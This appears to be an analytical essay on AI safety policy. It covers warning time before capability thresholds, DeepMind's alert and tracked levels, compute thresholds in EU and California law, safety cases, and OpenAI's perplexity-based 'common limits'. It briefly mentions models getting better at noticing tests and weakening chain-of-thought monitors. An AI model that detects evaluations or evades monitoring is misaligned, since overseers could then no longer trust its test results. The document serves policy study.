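OpenAI specified its safeguards for Critical cybersecurity in under four weeks, when it already had the model. How much warning a rule needs depends on three lengths of time: W, from the first warning until a model reaches the threshold; T, for testing the model; and L, the lead time for building and testing the safeguards. If a company waits for test results before it starts on the safeguards, they will be ready in time only if

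W > T + L.

If tests take three months and safeguards take six, the warning has to come more than nine months before the threshold. These testing and safeguard times are realistic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, and Anthropic spent about seven months on its level 3 safeguards. The table compares a step of 18 months with one of seven months, about the time OpenAI's models took to go from High to Critical in cybersecurity.

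| Length of step | When the first warning comes | Warning time | Months to spare if safeguards wait for tests | Months to spare if safeguards start at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | At the start of the step | 18 | 9 | 12 |
| 18 months | Halfway through | 9 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 months | At the start of the step | 7 | −2 | 1 |
| 7 months | Halfway through | 3.5 | −5.5 | −2.5 |

Where the number is negative, the company has to pause for that long, go ahead unprotected or weaken the requirement. With a seven-month step, it would need its first warning two months before its models reached the level below. It can save three months by starting on the safeguards at the first warning, so that W only has to exceed the longer of T and L, but some of that work will turn out to be unnecessary.

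A planner who doesn't know the size of the step can't solve the problem by taking an average. If 18 months and seven months are equally likely, the average is 12.5 months, which is longer than nine, but the rule still fails half the time. The pace can also change during a step. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising 90% faster in April 2024. At that faster pace, an 18-month step would take nine and a half months.

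### Google DeepMind's early alarms

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines critical capability levels, at which models without extra safeguards "may pose heightened risk of severe harm", as quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025). Below each critical level, it sets an "alert threshold" on a set of tests, meant to warn that a model could reach that level before the next round of testing.

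The first version of DeepMind's framework, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. DeepMind aimed to test its models after every 6-fold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. DeepMind promised an adequate safety buffer but gave no figure for it.

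The lead-time condition determines how large that buffer would have to be. Suppose a model falls just short of the alert threshold at one test, and only the compute rule triggers the next, after effective compute has grown 6-fold. If effective compute grows 9-fold a year, as in Anthropic's example, it rises another 5.2-fold (9^0.75) during the nine months of testing and building safeguards. The alert threshold therefore has to be about 31-fold below the critical level. If progress is twice as fast (81-fold a year), the gap is 162-fold, and DeepMind would have to recognise the danger in a model with less than 1% of the effective compute of the dangerous one. Anthropic gave up its own 6-fold buffer because it couldn't make the much easier prediction that buffer required.

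DeepMind dropped both intervals in the second version, in February 2025. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* describes a requirement to evaluate how close models are to critical levels, but DeepMind promised only to do so regularly, and more often if progress made the buffer inadequate. The third version, in September 2025, kept the early-warning tests and added broader assessments of each model's risks. Google DeepMind (2025) says it also applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, as a normal part of development. Neither the third version nor the April 2026 update seems to have restored a fixed interval.

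The April update added a second set of levels, called tracked capability levels, below the critical ones in some domains. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) identifies CBRN weapons and misalignment as two of these domains. OpenAI had removed its own lower levels exactly a year earlier. Google's new security standard, "level 2+", falls between two whole numbers, much like the "Level 2-plus" that carmakers invented.

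A tracked level gives outsiders advance warning only if capabilities rise in small enough steps for some model to land between that level and the dangerous one. If a single training run takes a model past both, the warning comes at the same time as the danger. The review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels and the higher security standard, but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. This is a serious weakness because the framework's most important number, the distance between the two levels, is not public.

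Google has since used both sets of levels. Its safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), assesses the company's most powerful model separately against the critical and tracked levels for CBRN weapons. AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google at first withheld Argon from the general public. A limited release gives a company more time after the model exists to build safeguards against public misuse, but it doesn't help with the safeguards needed during development, such as protection against theft.

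A company some way behind the leaders can set thresholds more easily because it can see how long the leaders took over each step. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for such companies, starts with cheap preliminary tests and sets "pre-hazard" thresholds below the hazardous ones, so that expensive testing can wait until a model crosses a pre-hazard threshold.

### Computing thresholds in law

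Lawmakers have mostly chosen a quantity that developers can count, the number of arithmetic operations used in training.

| Rule | Operations in training | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines, 2025 | More than 10²³ | The model probably counts as general-purpose, with duties such as documentation |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | The law presumes "systemic risk", and the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents |
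| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | The developer must publish a transparency report and, if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, a safety framework |

The first of these steps is exactly a factor of 100, and the second is exactly a factor of ten. Computing thresholds also give unusually early warning, because a company knows roughly how much computing power a training run will use before it starts. The AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵.

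But a given number of training operations yields more capability over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, they improve tenfold in 25 months. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations today would then roughly match one trained with 10²⁶ two years ago, so about two years of better algorithms would equal the whole step from the European threshold to the Californian one. From August 2024, when the AI Act entered into force, to December 2026, the same rate gives a 13-fold improvement. A developer could now match a model that was just over the European threshold in 2024 with fewer than 10²⁴ operations, less than a tenth of the threshold.

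More and more models pass the thresholds. GPT-4 was probably the first above 10²⁵, in 2023, and Epoch AI had identified more than 30 by June 2025. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that there would be 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. They also considered a relative threshold, which would cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This would keep regulators' attention on the leaders, but a model could stop being covered without becoming less dangerous.

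In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between computing power and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for compute thresholds to work. Reasoning models have since strengthened her case. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. The two were about equally good at predicting text after their initial training, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by also counting the operations used in reinforcement learning, but each of those operations may add much more or much less capability than one used in initial training.

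Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who defend compute thresholds, recommend them only as a first filter that shows which models need a closer look. Such a filter can flag many harmless models as long as it rarely misses a dangerous one. The AI Act works roughly this way. A developer can argue that its model above 10²⁵ poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold itself. California's technology department has to review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. Yearly reviews are frequent enough if algorithms improve by a factor of three a year, but not if they improve much faster.

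OpenAI uses a single process to assess "systemic" risks under the European law and "catastrophic" risks under the Californian one. For a company that large, the tenfold difference between the two laws' thresholds matters little in practice.

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, divide most major risks into tiers and estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached so far. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution. Unlike the capability ladders, the code therefore requires a company to state how long it expects the next step to take, and a regulator can later compare the estimate with what happened.

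### Risk thresholds and safety arguments

Another approach is to set a limit on acceptable harm instead of on a model's capabilities. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung give the example of a rule that forbids an AI system from raising the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider such thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, which are only a proxy for risk.

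As a simplified example, suppose n groups a year attempt a certain kind of attack, a model raises each group's chance of success by d, and safeguards stop a share s of the groups from using the model. The model then adds about n × d × (1 − s) successful attacks a year. If the limit is one extra attack in 1,000 years and there are ten groups and no safeguards, the model may raise each group's chance by 0.01 percentage points. If safeguards stop 90% of the groups, it may raise the chance by ten times as much. The limit therefore accounts for better safeguards automatically, without numbered levels. But it is hard to apply when n is uncertain. If n could be anywhere from three to 30, a model that just meets the limit at ten groups could add anywhere from 0.3 to three times the permitted number of attacks.

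Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung accept that companies can't yet estimate these risks reliably. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for their decisions. They think regulators are the most legitimate people to decide how much risk is acceptable. Using risk thresholds this way gives companies a reason to put a capability threshold in one place rather than another, but it brings back the question of how soon models will reach it.

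Other researchers want developers to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, describes four kinds of argument a developer can make: that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy although it could cause harm, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

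A safety case concerns one system in one setting, so it makes no assumption about the size of a step, though it may still depend on that size. If the case rests on a model's limited abilities, as METR's judgement of Anthropic's models mainly did, a more capable successor will need an argument about control or trustworthiness, with different evidence. The lead time is then the time it takes to build that argument, and nobody knows how long an argument about trustworthiness would take.

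### OpenAI's common limits

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed "common limits" that all leading developers would promise not to cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to the monitors that read a model's chain of thought. The proposal, in Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

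A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N tokens that actually came next, its log-perplexity is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N.

A lower log-perplexity is better. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, so a log-perplexity of 0.69 is a perplexity of about 2, which means that, on average, the model is as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. OpenAI measures log-perplexity after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and before reinforcement learning. Researchers also call it "pretraining loss".

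Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7. He doesn't know what those capabilities will be and says developers may not be testing for them today. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment on OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted "which capabilities would fall where on this y-axis." Perplexity therefore measures exactly how much a model's predictions improve from one step to the next, but not how much more dangerous the model becomes.

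Progress along the scale has also sped up abruptly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on a sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

| | At 0.022 a year | At 0.156 a year |
|---|---|---|
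| Time to cross Pachocki's window, 0.02 wide | 11 months | 6 to 7 weeks |
| Distance from the limit at which a nine-month warning must come | 0.017 | 0.117 |

An alarm set in 2025 at 0.02 from a limit, intended to give nearly 11 months' warning, would have given less than seven weeks in 2026.

The faster pace may not last. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years of ordinary research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. If so, the fall is partly a one-off, and the pace should drop once OpenAI has caught up. The philosopher Toby Ord has asked whether the curve's shape reflects how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that the test data are limited.

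A bigger problem is that perplexity misses much of the progress in AI models. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same perplexity, though OpenAI released them nearly three years apart. A limit set just below GPT-4's log-perplexity would have allowed almost everything OpenAI achieved with reasoning models up to late 2025.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much a limit on perplexity would slow progress. He used log-perplexity and release date to predict the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on Epoch AI's capabilities index. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If this also holds for the leading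 companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, such a limit could at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

Halving the pace of progress would be enough in the earlier example. At 52% of normal speed, a seven-month step takes about 13 months, which leaves four months to spare after testing and building safeguards. At 75%, it takes just over nine months, which leaves almost none. This assumes that dangerous abilities slow down as much as the general index does, which may be too optimistic for cybersecurity, where reinforcement learning works especially well.

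Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with his company's loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Lorica describes two. Companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, which is harder to align, and they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

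A smaller difficulty is comparing companies. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and the log-perplexities of its tokens add up to 90 for each. A model that splits the passage into 120 tokens scores 0.75 per token, and one that splits it into 150 scores 0.60. Anthropic would appear closer to the limit even if its models were no better at prediction. OpenAI's staff replied that adjusting for this is easy, and Ivanov's analysis did so. Manheim objects that a company proposing a common rule in good faith should make the adjustment itself.

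Cheating is harder to rule out. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite, because it would give zero probability to any text containing that letter. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might miss a subtler one, or disagree about whether a new training method counted as cheating. Larsen and colleagues still consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a safety case. On balance, they support the proposal if a reasonable third party judges compliance, though Pachocki didn't name one.

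OpenAI included the idea in a broader plan on 30 November. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, Brockman and OpenAI, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. At each successive threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate, beginning with people's ability to monitor the model. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) points out that OpenAI specified neither the first threshold nor the evidence a developer would need to pass it.

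The monitoring requirement may be the hardest part to meet. Pachocki expects the main methods of checking a model's alignment to get worse as models enter the window, and models to get better at noticing tests. Nobody knows how long the research needed to solve this will take. If developers reach the limit first, the rule becomes an indefinite pause, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies have so far left open whether companies would accept one.

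### The case for deciding in advance

Holden Karnofsky made the general case for fixed thresholds in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a year and a half before Anthropic published the rewrite he led. An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model can do X, the company will have safeguards Y in place or delay the model. Karnofsky argued that people who disagree about when, or whether, AI will become dangerous can still agree on what to do if it does. Someone who expects AI never to become dangerous gives up little by promising to respond to the danger. Engineers also learn from the commitment which safeguards to build before they need them.

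METR had made a similar argument in 2023, when it proposed the kind of policy that Anthropic was the first to adopt. METR hoped to win over both people who wanted AI development to stop soon and people who thought it was too early to worry.

The part about agreement has held up well. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts 12 companies with such policies, and reports that every policy in its original comparison used capability thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a policy, and four more joined later. But it is easy to agree on a threshold while it is far away. Anthropic rewrote its commitments and OpenAI announced a rewrite when their models were close to important thresholds or past them, which is when the commitments were supposed to matter.

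A threshold helped engineers prepare only if the company had also specified the safeguards that crossing it would require. Anthropic had specified them for level 3 well in advance, but OpenAI had not specified them for Critical. Since both companies had a threshold, the difference is evidence for specifying safeguards early, even if the threshold's definition later turns out to be wrong.

Some critics would replace fixed thresholds with regular assessments of each model, as Anthropic largely has. This helps when a threshold describes the wrong danger, or when the evidence is too ambiguous to say whether a model has crossed it. Frequent assessment also gives earlier warning. Suppose a step takes 18 months and the safeguards take nine months to build. Yearly tests can detect the start of the step up to 12 months late, leaving only six months to build the safeguards, while quarterly tests leave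 at least 15. But the safeguards still take just as long to build, and a company that hasn't said in advance what result would make it stop can always find a reason to continue.

Other critics want to limit the pace of progress, which would make each step take longer whether or not anyone knows its size. Larsen and colleagues think progress should slow now, without waiting for a threshold, because control of AI systems, security and society's readiness are already inadequate. In a comment on Manheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that restricting the creation of models above a given capability is the wrong way to slow down. He prefers caps on computing power or, failing that, mandatory delays before deployment. He also doubts that anyone will soon have strong evidence that it is safe to resume.

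A limit on the pace of AI research has to specify which quantity it limits. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are improving about twice as fast as before. Better algorithms are only one source of that progress, so she estimates that they must be improving two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and faster work has to produce the whole gain, the work must speed up by the square of two to three, or four to nine times. After allowing for diminishing returns, she estimates a speed-up of about ten times, though she is very uncertain. A law that allowed research to go "twice as fast" would therefore permit or forbid the current situation depending on which of these speed-ups it limited.

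Limits on pace also tend to let progress build up and then arrive quickly once the limit ends, which critics call an overhang. Suppose a limit stops larger training runs for a year while researchers make algorithms three times as efficient. When the limit ends, effective compute can triple at once. At a normal pace of 9-fold a year, that would take six months, so a step that normally takes a year would be half finished on the first day. Larsen and colleagues reply that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained, and that developers could lift a limit gradually. They also propose restricting research into better pretraining algorithms, although that is harder to check than a training run.

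Thresholds and limits on pace can work together, because thresholds determine which safeguards a company should build and a slower pace gives it more time to build them. OpenAI now asks for something close to this combination. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), its head of global affairs calls for mandatory national rules based on capability and shared standards for when development should slow or stop. He writes that if developers can't meet a safety standard without slowing down, the standard should come first. He adds that leading laboratories still largely set their own rules for these risks, which is why the company wants independent verification.
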